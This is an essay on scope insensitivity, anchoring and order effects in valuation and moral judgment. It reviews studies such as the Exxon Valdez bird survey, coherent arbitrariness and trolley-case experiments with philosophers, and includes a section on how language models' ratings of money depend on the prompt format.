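Even if a relief agency described all its programmes in the same way, its staff might value one that saves 10,000 people hardly more than one that saves 100. Valuing a benefit or harm almost the same however many people it affects is called scope insensitivity. It gives each person in the larger programme less weight, though it doesn't look like partiality because nobody has singled out a group to favour. Making the agency's values consistent could remove this unequal weighting or make it permanent.

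### What people offered to save the birds

The best-known evidence comes from a dispute over money after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989. That year, a US appeals court ruled that claims for damage to nature could include the value people place on it even if they never use it. Economists estimate this value by asking people how much they would pay to prevent some harm, a method called contingent valuation. Exxon paid a team of economists to test the method's accuracy.

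For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues gave questionnaires to 1,205 adults at two shopping malls near Atlanta. Participants read that migrating waterfowl die when they land in ponds of waste oil, and that the government could require the owners to cover the ponds with wire nets, which would raise the price of oil products. One group read that the nets would save about 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and another 200,000. Everyone then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year in higher prices.

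| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's migrating waterfowl, as described | Average offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | "much less than 1%" | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | "less than 1%" | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | "about 2%" | $88 | $25 |

These figures leave out 29% of the answers, mostly from people who gave no number or objected to the question. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. In a companion experiment, people offered no more to reduce the harm from all oil spills than from small spills alone. William Desvousges later recalled expecting the bird survey to pass such a simple test.

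### Whether better surveys respond to numbers

The economist Richard Carson defended contingent valuation. He had a stake in the dispute, having used the method to estimate the harm from the spill (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003, *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*). In his reply to the critics, *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), he accepts that the bird study probably counts as a case of insensitivity but blames its design. He argues that people filling in a form at a mall have little reason to pay close attention, and that a few very large offers can hide a difference between groups.

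Two other researchers had given the same bird questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud as they answered. They found that the number of birds did not significantly affect how much people offered. When Carson removed the six largest offers, the averages were $38, $45 and $61. He also lists more than 30 studies in which people offered significantly more for a larger benefit. In 19 of them, much of the benefit was something people value without using, such as the preservation of old forests and the owls that live there.

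This is strong evidence against the claim that people always ignore numbers. But a survey passes a scope test if people offer more for the larger benefit, however small the increase. In the think-aloud data, a hundredfold increase in birds raised the average offer by about 60%. If value grew as a power of the number of birds, the exponent would be about 0.1, compared with 1 if value were proportional to the number. Carson argues that economic theory doesn't say how large the increase should be. People might also doubt that a government could deliver a very large programme. In one of the studies he lists, respondents offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve three quarters of them.

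Kevin Boyle, a co-author of the bird study, wrote in a foreword to its 2010 reissue that it was still difficult to establish whether people's answers to such surveys depend on scope. He pointed out that people who see only one number have nothing to compare it with, whereas shoppers can compare products. Researchers had therefore moved towards surveys that let people choose between different levels of a benefit. Answers to these surveys seemed more sensitive to scope, but some evidence suggested that they overstated what people would really pay even more than answers to the older surveys did.

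Some economists now use a stricter "adding-up" test, which compares what people would pay for a whole programme with the sum of what they would pay for its parts, bought one after another. In a long-running argument with Desvousges and two colleagues about such a test, Whitehead (2024) accepts that he made one mistake but says that correcting it leaves his conclusions unchanged, and that most of the other practices they criticize are fairly standard. Adding-up tests come closer to testing coherence than scope tests do, because someone can offer more for a larger programme and still value the parts and the whole inconsistently.

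### Fifteen hundred lives in a small camp or a large one

People also discount human lives when many others are in danger. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, call this "psychophysical numbing", by analogy with a candle, which is easier to notice in a dark room than in a bright one.

In one of their experiments, 162 students read about Rwandan refugees who would die of disease without clean water. A country could send a plane that would purify enough water to keep about 1,500 patients alive each day. The students rated how beneficial this would be for camps of 11,000 and 250,000 refugees, on a scale from 0 to 8. The average was 6.5 for the small camps and 4.5 for the large ones. They would have sent the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. Cutting the equipment's chance of working from 100%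 to 60% mattered much less, lowering the average rating by only about 0.3.

These results exclude the 17% of students who mistakenly thought the plane would save more people in the small camps. The others might have given the large camps lower ratings because they feared riots or reinfection in a crowded camp. But Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues argue that such fears would have lowered the ratings most where a large camp had almost no other clean water, and they found no greater discount there.

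In another experiment, 165 students decided how many lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. They considered diseases that killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year, each on a separate page. About 65% required more lives to be saved for the deadlier diseases, with median answers of 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% required the same number every time, with a median of only 100.

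The same students then ranked three treatments that would save 10,000 people from the least deadly disease, 15,000 from the next and 20,000 from the deadliest. This time a majority gave first place to the treatment that would save the most people, and only 16% ranked the treatments by the proportion of patients saved. The new question showed the treatments side by side, but it also gave the number of lives each would save, so it isn't clear which change mattered more.

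### How splitting a programme changes its value

Suppose the relief agency values a programme that saves n people at √n. One programme that saves 10,000 people is then worth 100. If the agency divides the same 10,000 people among a hundred programmes that save 100 people each, every programme is worth 10 and together they are worth 1,000. The same people survive either way, so the agency has assigned two different values to the same outcome.

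A supplier could exploit this by offering small programmes in exchange for a large one, and then describing the small programmes as a single large one before making the next offer:

| The agency gives up | Value | The agency accepts | Total value | People saved afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One programme for 10,000 people | 100 | 101 programmes for one person each | 101 | 101 |
| One programme for those 101 people | 10.0 | 11 programmes for one person each | 11 | 11 |
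| One programme for those 11 people | 3.3 | Four programmes for one person each | 4 | 4 |

The agency prefers every swap, but its staff would surely agree that saving four people is worse than saving 10,000. They would probably notice the problem long before the last swap, but a milder version could easily go unnoticed. For example, if a foundation scores each grant application separately, applicants who split a large project into several small ones will get a higher total score.

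It would be inconsistent to pay $25 to save 200,000 birds through one programme but $2,500 to save the same birds through a hundred programmes. The bird study doesn't show people doing this, because each household valued only one programme. A household might have been willing to pay $25 for the first 2,000 birds and nothing for any more, which would be consistent, if hard to believe.

### Deciding one case at a time

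Splitting causes trouble when an agency adds up values it assigned separately. An agency can also go wrong by considering each decision on its own, even if it never adds anything up. Most people did this when they picked the worse combination in Tversky and Kahneman's pair of choices about money. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, call this habit "narrow bracketing" and prove that the problem is much more general.

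Suppose the agency, still using √n, faces two emergencies. In one, it can save 110 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 400 people or nobody. It saves the 110, because √110 is about 10.5 and the gamble is worth 10. In the other, it can save 680 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 500 or 900. It chooses the gamble, because the gamble is worth about 26.2 and the certain rescue about 26.1.

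Together, these choices save either 610 or 1,010 people, with equal probability. The opposite choices in both emergencies would have saved either 680 or 1,080. The agency therefore saves 70 fewer people whatever happens, although each choice looked right by itself.

The mistake arises because the agency is more cautious when it starts from nothing. In the first emergency it gives up 90 lives on average to avoid the gamble, but in the second it won't give up even 20. Rabin and Weizsäcker show that whenever the amount someone will give up for certainty varies in this way, some pair of unrelated choices would lead them into such a loss. People are safe only if their caution stays the same when every possible outcome improves by the same amount. Valuing lives in proportion to their number meets this condition, and so does one family of curves. But an agency that used one of those curves for each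 programme and added up the results would still value a programme differently after splitting it.

Most people seem to decide one case at a time. When Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with small amounts of real money, 28% of participants chose the worse combination. In a survey of the US population about large hypothetical sums, 66% chose it when they saw the choices separately and 6% when they saw the four possible combinations. Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people made about 89% of the decisions in the whole survey in isolation.

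### Two ways to make the values consistent

The agency could keep valuing programmes separately if splitting them made no difference. Let f(n) be the value of a programme that saves n people. For any two numbers a and b, it would need

f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b)

A programme that saves two people would then be worth 2f(1), and in general f(n) = n × f(1), so the value has to be proportional to the number saved. This removes the discount, since each person adds the same amount however large the programme is.

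Alternatively, the agency could keep its curve but apply it only once, to the total number of people saved by everything it does:

V = √(n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

The 10,000 people are now worth 100 whether they are in one programme or a hundred. The agency would refuse the supplier's first swap, because √101 is only about 10. No other series of swaps could exploit it either, for the same reason that none could exploit an agency with fixed weights. This also holds for other rising curves, such as the logarithmic ones researchers have fitted to GPT-4o's choices about lives saved.

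When the results are certain and only lives matter, the curved total leads to the same choices as the proportional rule, because saving more people always raises V. The discount reappears when the agency doesn't know how large a disaster will be. Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to be small or large, and the agency will save 100 people if it is small and 10,000 if it is large. The agency has room for one more crate, which could contain either a drug that would save one more person in a small outbreak or a drug that would save nine more in a large one.

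The first drug would raise V by 0.050 if the outbreak were small, and the second would raise it by 0.045 if the outbreak were large. The agency therefore packs the drug that saves one person. It counts a victim of the large outbreak about a tenth as much as a victim of the small one, using a fixed rule that no supplier can exploit. The rule also satisfies anonymity, which makes weights equal in a weighted sum but doesn't prevent people from counting for less because they are among many.

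### When each disaster has its own curve

An agency could come closer to what the students did by using a separate curve for each disaster. Suppose it assigns each disease a value of −√D, where D is the number of deaths. The three treatments the students ranked would then score as follows:

| Deaths a year without treatment | Deaths with treatment | Lives saved | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|---|
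| 15,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 51.8 |
| 160,000 | 145,000 | 15,000 | 19.2 |
| 290,000 | 270,000 | 20,000 | 18.9 |

The agency would fund the first treatment and save 10,000 fewer people than it could have with the third. It would also violate anonymity, since its choice depends on which disease a person has. But if the list of diseases is fixed, its preferences are still coherent.

If the list can change, splitting becomes a problem again. Suppose doctors decide that the deadliest disease is really two diseases, each of which kills 145,000 people a year, and the treatment would reduce each toll to 135,000. The gain rises from 18.9 to 26.7, although the treatment saves the same people. To stay consistent, the agency needs a rule for what counts as one disaster, and people in need would have good reason to dispute that rule.

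### Whether the discount is defensible

It can be reasonable to value each additional bird less as the number saved grows. Someone who saves waterfowl may care mainly about the survival of the flock, and once the flock is safe, saving more birds adds little. Carson notes that surveys often find that people value each further improvement less than the last, as economists expect of most goods.

A household's offer can also level off because its budget is limited, not because it values the additional birds less. Paying a hundred times as much for a hundred times as many birds would leave less for food and rent. A relief agency that counted everyone equally might likewise spend less per person in a very large disaster because its money would run out.

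People in danger are harder to treat like birds in a flock. An agency might want to save enough villagers for their village to survive, and this could justify giving priority to some of them. But the agency would then be valuing the village as well as the people, and that reason wouldn't apply to a disease whose victims are scattered across a country.

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues hold that in most circumstances "a life is a life". They think the value of saving a hundred people should not depend on how many others remain in danger, or on whether rescuers reach those hundred first or last. A patient loses just as much by dying when thousands of others are dying too, and the others' plight would be a strange reason to do less to save her.

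The students themselves seem to have disagreed about whether camp size should matter. In a smaller experiment, about 42% thought it made no difference whether a programme saved 4,500 people in a small camp or a large one, while 44% thought it was better to save them in the small camp. Many of those who said it made no difference had nevertheless favoured the small camp when they compared each programme with an unrelated one, such as road repairs. For them, discounting lives saved in the larger camp seems to be a bias they wouldn't defend. Others apparently believed in the discount, and pointing out an inconsistency might only lead them to apply it more carefully.

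Slovic (2006), in *Psychic Numbing and Genocide*, observes that most people will go to great lengths to help one person in need but become indifferent when that person is "one of many". Slovic, Zionts and colleagues (2013), in *Psychic numbing and mass atrocity*, conclude that feelings can't be our only guide to mass atrocities, and that we also need laws and institutions based on a reasoned view of our obligations. That seems right for an agency that decides who gets medicine. A curve fitted to its staff's feelings would be consistent, but the staff would have trouble explaining it to the people in the larger camp, whereas the proportional rule is easier to justify to everyone affected.

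### Language models that rate sums of money

If an AI system helped run the agency, the kind of value staff got from it could depend on how they asked for its ratings. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose amounts from £0.20 to £12, on a scale from −50 to 50. The ratings concerned money, not lives, and they do not take the ratings as evidence that the models feel anything.

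When nine chat models rated each amount of money in a separate prompt, their ratings grew as a power of the amount, with exponents between 0.01 and 0.37. At an exponent of 0.2, a £12 win would be rated only about 2.3 times as high as a £0.20 win, although it is 60 times as much money. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest exponents, at 0.03 or less, and gave nearly the same rating to every win.

Marks and Vollberg tested two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, in other formats too. They repeated the experiment with percentage changes in the price of a stock:

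| How the model gave its ratings | Exponents for sums of money | Exponents for stock prices |
|---|---|---|
| Each amount in a separate prompt | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| One at a time, with its earlier ratings in view | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| All amounts in one list | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

The ratings became almost proportional once the models could compare the amounts. Part of this change might have come from rating a whole list at once, which is a different kind of task. But the exponents also rose when the models answered one question at a time and could see their earlier ratings. People's judgments can also change when they see options side by side, as psychologists have found with job candidates.

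The curved ratings may matter less than they seem to. When choosing between gambles and certain amounts, most models usually took the option with the higher expected payoff, and their ratings didn't reliably predict these choices better than the sums of money did. This fits with the change in the ratings, since a choice always involves a comparison. An agency that asked a model to score its programmes separately and then funded the highest scores would therefore be relying on the kind of answer in which size has the least influence.

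Asking for all the scores in one list might not be enough, even if models treat lives as they treat money, because the scale stops at 50. If a model gave the largest programme on every list a score near 50 and scored the others in proportion, a life would count ten times as much on a list that went up to 100 people as on one that went up to 1,000. Marks and Vollberg used a single range of amounts, and they suggest testing scales with no upper limit.

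## Prices anchored on an arbitrary number: consistency around a bad starting point

The language models' ratings came close to proportional when the models saw every amount together, but proportional values can still be based on a wrong first figure. An agency might value saving 200 people at exactly twice as much as saving 100, yet have no good reason for the figure it gave to saving 100. Economists have studied how people arrive at such first figures, mostly by asking them to price wine, chocolates and unpleasant noises.

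### A first price and the prices that follow

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students treated the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars. They said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. Some of these answers could lead to a real purchase.

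Although the digits have nothing to do with the value of a cordless keyboard, students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered $56 for one on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Across the six products, students with above-median numbers offered 57% to 107% more than the rest. Psychologists call a number that shifts a judgment this way an anchor.

Almost every student's offers were still consistent with one another. More than 95% offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. Yet the fifth of students with the highest arbitrary numbers offered about $28 for the ordinary wine, while the fifth with the lowest offered about $12 for the better one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of consistent rankings and arbitrary price levels "coherent arbitrariness".

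The students might have taken the digits as a hint about shop prices, so the next experiments used something not sold in shops, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. After 132 people had heard 30 seconds of it, the experimenters asked one group whether they would listen again for 10¢ and another group whether they would for 50¢. A third group saw no price. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, over nine rounds with real sounds and payments.

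The 10¢ group asked for 40¢ on average, the 50¢ group for 60¢ and the third group for 44¢. All three wanted more for longer sounds, in similar ratios. After each answer, people had to say whether they would accept 5¢ less or 5¢ more, and the computer flagged any contradiction. This put them under some pressure to be consistent, but the check could only catch contradictions within one person's answers. The gap between the groups showed no sign of narrowing over the nine rounds.

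In a version with 90 students and sounds ten times as long, the anchor was a sum between $0 and $9.99 taken from each student's social security number. Students with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average and the others for $5.76. The order of the sounds mattered too:

| Length of sound | Average price, shortest sound first | Average price, longest sound first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
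| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Both groups charged more for longer sounds. But their first prices, $3.78 and $5.16, were fairly close, even though one sound was six times as long as the other. Each group then adjusted up or down from its first price, and the two ended up about $2 apart on every sound.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might think that anything from $5 to $30 is reasonable for the ordinary wine and anything from $10 to $50 for the better one. If her digits are 25, that price falls within both ranges, so she may decide whether to buy for almost any reason. But once she has agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary wine, she must value the better one at more than that. Similarly, an agency that accepts any rate from ½ to 2 between two towns might have little basis for the first rate it has to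 name, which could then become a precedent.

If first answers work as precedents, early anchors should matter more than late ones. To test this, the experimenters played three different sounds to 44 students, suggesting 10¢, 50¢ and 90¢ in that order to some and in the reverse order to others. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three prices, but those who had started at 90¢ asked for 63¢, while those who had started at 10¢ asked for 45¢, even though they had just considered an offer of 90¢.

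The 90 students' prices were coherent only across the comparisons they had made. Their anchors made no clear difference when they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, even though students with high anchors wanted more money for the noise. If one of these students had priced the blood test with a low number in mind, her prices could have contradicted her own ranking.

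Anchors can also set the rate at which people trade one harm for another, with no money involved. Another 59 people tasted a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. Half considered whether they would rather drink a medium-sized cup of it or hear the noise for one minute, and the other half considered the same question with three minutes of noise. They all then made a series of choices between drinks and noises. On average, the one-minute group would put up with 82 seconds of noise to avoid a drink, and the three-minute group would put up with 162. Both groups would put up with more noise to avoid a larger drink.

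### How large the effect now looks

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the product experiment in a laboratory, with anchors that a computer drew at random. In the original, the correlation between a student's number and their offer ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. In the repeat, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 when 79 students named selling prices, and was close to zero for every product when another 78 named buying prices. A financial calculator seemed to be an exception, because sellers with anchors in the top fifth asked about three times as much for it as those in the bottom fifth. But buyers in the top fifth offered less for it than those in the bottom fifth, so the sellers' result may have been chance. Fudenberg and colleagues found no effect on prices for lotteries.

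*On the effect of anchoring on valuations when the anchor is transparently uninformative* (Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof, 2020) reports a larger test, in which 316 students rolled a die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, decided whether to sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named their lowest selling price. The half with higher rolls asked for €6.07 on average and the other half for €5.79, a difference that was not statistically significant.

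They also compared experiments that used real payments. One, by Maniadis, Tufano and List in 2014, repeated the noise experiment. Its high-anchor group asked for 29% more than the low-anchor group, compared with 50% more in the original. Across all the experiments, anchors shifted prices when people could have taken them for information, and did so most for unfamiliar goods. When people knew that a number was random, it had no effect. Social security numbers fall in between, since about a third of the participants in one earlier study had thought theirs was informative. The largest body of data comes from more than 19,000 people who could pay what they wanted for something. A higher suggested amount raised their payments by about 13%.

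Anchoring in general looks more robust. Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 1,280 comparisons of high and low anchors, many of them about matters of fact, and found an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations. It too reports weaker or no effects when the anchors are random numbers or when people have money at stake. An earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, includes a new experiment with 1,968 people in which payment did not weaken the effect.

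The best estimate is that a number people know to be random has roughly no effect on prices, although this rests on only two papers. Numbers that look relevant do have an effect, usually a smaller one than was found in 2003. Ioannidis and colleagues conclude that people are too easily persuaded that a number means something. This is not very reassuring for an agency, because the arbitrary figures in its files are seldom labeled as such. If somebody types a rate of three to one into a draft as a placeholder, the next reader may well take it for a finding.

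### Charging people for their contradictions

A trader cannot exploit a consistent set of prices, even if its starting point was arbitrary, but he can exploit preference reversals. In the classic experiment, people compare a safe bet, such as a 90% chance of $10, with a long shot, such as a 20% chance of $50. Many choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose one of them values the long shot at $9 and the safe bet at $7. A trader can sell her the long shot for $9, swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and buy that back for $7, leaving her with no bet and $2 less than she started with.

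She could stop this by lowering her price for the long shot, raising her price for the safe bet or choosing the long shot. As with the relief agency's conflicting rates, consistency doesn't determine which judgment she should change.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, had people make trades in which they lost money each time they contradicted themselves. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, these people quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they did the same when they met new pairs of bets.

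Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, found that the lesson spread to questions where no money was at stake, including imaginary lotteries for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People stopped reversing by lowering their prices, mainly for the long shot, so that their prices matched their choices. This fits the noise experiments, in which anchors changed prices but not the ranking of annoyances. Plausibly, people are surer which of two things they prefer than how many dollars either is worth, and they change the judgment they are less sure of.

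However, participants may have learned to be wary of long shots rather than to be consistent. In a later experiment, Cherry and Shogren found that people who had been through a money pump then valued other unlikely prizes less, even when there was no choice for their price to contradict. Hypothetical examples of money pumps had the same effect as real losses.

Loomes and colleagues doubt that we can learn much about everyday behaviour from these findings. The participants lost money within minutes of giving the answers that caused the loss. Outside the laboratory, people rarely meet such an obvious money pump except in confidence tricks. They probably avoid those by following rules of thumb, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than by having consistent preferences.

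### What repeated trading does to prices

Ordinary markets apply a milder pressure, and some economists expect it to reveal what people really want. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden compare this idea with the rival shaping hypothesis that people adjust their values towards the prices they see.

People usually ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and in many experiments this gap shrinks as they repeat an auction. Suppose five people would pay $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6 for a mug, and would ask $6, $7, $8, $9 and $10 to part with one. In a common type of auction, the highest bidder buys at the second-highest bid, here $5, and the lowest asker sells at the second-lowest ask, here $7. If everyone then moves halfway towards the price in their own auction, the middle bid rises from $4 to $4.50 and the middle ask falls from $8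 to $7.50. The gap narrows from $4 to $3 without anyone learning anything about the mug, so this kind of change can be mistaken for learning.

Knetsch, Tang and Thaler distinguished between the two explanations in 2001 by changing which bid set the price. With ten people and the usual rule, bids for mugs rose over time and asks fell. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest ask set the price, bids fell and asks rose. So the same people repeating the same task would look more consistent under one rule and less consistent under the other, which is hard to explain if repetition uncovers fixed values.

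When Ariely and colleagues auctioned their noise to 53 students in groups of six to eight, the bids within each group moved closer together. But everyone in a group had seen the same anchor, either 10¢ or $1, and the 10¢ groups did not converge with the $1 groups. Sellers earned an average of 8¢ per sound in the 10¢ groups and 59¢ in the $1 groups.

Many errors in markets also cost people nothing. Someone who overvalues a mug but is still outbid loses no money, so they have no reason to reconsider. In their 2007 experiment, Loomes and colleagues controlled for shaping and found that repetition reduced the gap between buying and selling prices but did not eliminate preference reversals.

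The evidence that market prices shape people's values is mixed. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, found that people's values shifted with both the prices they had been led to expect and the prices they then saw. But Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found little sign of people moving towards observed prices, and participants instead lowered their bids after bad results. With just enough experience the usual preference reversal disappeared, but with more experience the opposite one appeared, with people choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safe bet. Their answers seem to have become consistent for a while because their falling bids happened to pass the level that matched their choices.

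### From prices to weights on people

Participants in these experiments priced things they would own, drink or hear. None of them put a value on another person, and if an anchor misled them, they were the ones who lost out.

Suppose a relief agency sets one life in A equal to k lives in B, where k is a placeholder from a draft. It then judges, for good reasons, that one life in B equals two in C, and works out that one life in A equals 2k in C. Converting from A to B to C and back to A returns the original number whether k is 1, 3 or 300, so an auditor who checked only for consistency would approve any of these values.

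A student who doubles all her prices will buy more, but only the ratios between an agency's weights matter. An anchor therefore biases the agency only if it affects some towns more than others. This could happen if separate offices priced their own rescues. The office for A might start from an old grant of $60,000 per life and the office for B from one of $40,000. Even if each office ranked its own projects sensibly, the agency would still pay up to one and a half times as much to save a life in A as in B.

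Valuing lives also has an obvious default, unlike pricing noise. Staff who have to name a rate between lives in two towns might say "one to one" whatever number they have just read. Anchors would probably have more effect on questions that equality doesn't answer, such as how many broken legs are as bad as one death.

The experiments on exploitation may apply less well to the agency. People revised their prices soon after losing their own money, but when the agency makes a bad trade, the patients bear the loss and the staff might never hear of it. If the agency looked to other agencies for guidance, shaping would pull it towards their rate, even if that rate were biased.

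Because people have moral standing and wine doesn't, we could be more willing to correct an arbitrary starting value when it applies to people. A student who learned that her social security number had set her price for a keyboard might not mind, and might keep the keyboard. But staff who learned that a placeholder had set the value of their patients' lives would presumably want to change it, even though all the rates in the manual were consistent with each other.

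## People comparing their own judgments: trolley cases and job candidates

Staff seldom find out that one of their figures began as a placeholder, so they have to look for mistakes by comparing their own judgments. If two judgments conflict, at least one has to change, and it may not be the biased one. In one experiment, employers who compared job candidates side by side relied less on gender stereotypes. In other experiments, philosophers who judged two moral dilemmas in a row tended to make their two verdicts consistent, so their conclusions depended on which dilemma they had read first.

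### Which dilemma comes first

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested whether the order of moral dilemmas sways professional philosophers less than other people. Their best-known pair comes from the trolley problem. A runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone acts. In Switch, a bystander can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path, which kills him. Participants rated each action on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The table shows how many gave both actions the same rating, according to Schwitzgebel (2011):

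| | Read Switch first | Read Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| The 91 philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

Most people think it is wrong to push the man, whichever case they read first. Their view of Switch is easier to change. If they have just condemned Push, they tend to condemn Switch as well, but if they start by approving of Switch, they don't go on to approve of Push. The order in which people read the cases presumably can't affect whether the two actions are morally alike.

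### A principle to fit the verdict

At the end of the questionnaire, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine is the standard explanation of why Push might be worse than Switch, since in Push the man's body stops the boxcar, while in Switch the death on the sidetrack plays no part in saving the others.

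*The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62% of philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. The questionnaire also included a pair of cases about moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits either a tree or a girl. Among philosophers, 70% endorsed the doctrine when the order of both pairs encouraged them to treat the cases in each pair differently, compared with 28% when both orders encouraged them to treat the cases alike. Among those with a PhD and a background in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%.

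This is a form of hardening, because a verdict that depends on reading order might change next week, but a principle chosen to fit that verdict applies to every case of the same kind. The philosophers who treated the cases alike and rejected the doctrine were consistent, and so were those who distinguished the cases and accepted it. Checking their answers for contradictions wouldn't have revealed that some of them would have taken the opposite position if they had read the cases in a different order.

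A new director of the relief agency could make the same mistake with its two guidelines. If she read the medicine guideline first, she might decide that A deserves priority because it is nearer to headquarters, and rewrite the rescue guideline to match. If she started with the rescue guideline, she might find an equally good reason to give B priority.

A reader of Schwitzgebel's post objected that looking for principles that explain our judgments about cases is how ethics ought to work. Schwitzgebel replied that a principle found this way could still be true. His complaint is that the judgments depended on something the philosophers themselves wouldn't accept as a reason.

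However, the shift in principles may not be reliable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, ran a similar test with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. The order again changed how people rated the cases, but philosophers endorsed the doctrine at similar rates, 59% after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. The margin of error rules out a gap as large as the original 16 points. The new questionnaire left out the moral luck cases and differed in other ways, which might explain the result, but too few philosophers took the version closest to the original to tell.

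Another finding did fit the earlier pattern. Instead of Push, some participants read Drop, in which the bystander pulls a lever that drops someone into the boxcar's path, without touching them. Philosophers who had read Push were more likely than those who had read Drop to say that harming someone face to face is worse than harming them impersonally (16% against 10%), and less likely to say that it is better (22% against 32%).

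There is little evidence that such accidents last outside the laboratory. Schwitzgebel doubts that one questionnaire permanently changes anyone's mind. He and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and saw no strong relationship between the order of the cases and the authors' conclusions.

A whole field might share a starting point, though, which comparing its papers wouldn't reveal. The philosopher Mike Otsuka has wondered whether this happened with a variant in which the sidetrack loops back towards the five, so that the death of the one person on it saves the five. Moral philosophers widely accept diverting the trolley in such cases, but they first encountered these cases alongside Switch. When Otsuka showed students a case like Push first, a majority of those who raised their hands thought it wrong to kill the one person in a looping version too.

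### Reflection and expertise

The 2015 experiment also tested whether careful thought reduces the effect of case order. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were asked to consider arguments on both sides, variants of each case and other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long as the rest and gave both actions the same rating less often (39% of the time, compared with 54%). But the order of the cases affected their answers as much as everyone else's.

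Expertise in ethics didn't reduce the order effect either. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26% rated the cases the same after reading Switch first and 56% after reading it second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, but nothing suggests that theirs was smaller. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were no less sensitive to order.

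The same participants answered two versions of Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic problem, one worded in lives saved and the other in deaths. On the version they saw first, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble if it was worded in deaths and 32% if it was worded in lives saved. The second version used the opposite wording, which affected their answers less. People who had started with deaths, for example, were more willing to gamble on the lives-saved version than people who saw that version first. Participants' answers had become somewhat more consistent, but the wording they happened to see first influenced both.

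This result also counts against Mandel's suggestion that people read the numbers as minimums. They could just as easily have read them that way in the second problem, so the wording should have had the same influence there.

### Whether the philosophers were really inconsistent

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini finds the 2012 results puzzling because philosophers already know these cases. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should be able to remember her usual answer, and nothing in a questionnaire can change what she said last year. Rini concludes that those who shifted probably had no settled view. This is a problem only because they claim that their intuitions are reliable and build theories on them. She also points out that the order of the cases affected only a minority, which she puts at 42% of philosophers for the doctrine of double effect. That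 figure is a minimum, because anyone who shifted in the opposite direction would have reduced the gap between the groups.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants about the stability of their opinions, partly to answer Rini. She replied that people outside this debate may understand "stable" differently, and that few professionals like to call their own opinions unstable.

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood suggest in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* that people who rate the second case differently may have learned something from the first, which isn't irrational. Schwitzgebel (2015) thinks experts are unlikely to learn anything about such familiar cases in a few minutes, but he agrees that two studies are hardly decisive. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) also describes the question as far from settled, since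 researchers had tested only a handful of biases on moral philosophers.

### How a verdict changes the arguments for it

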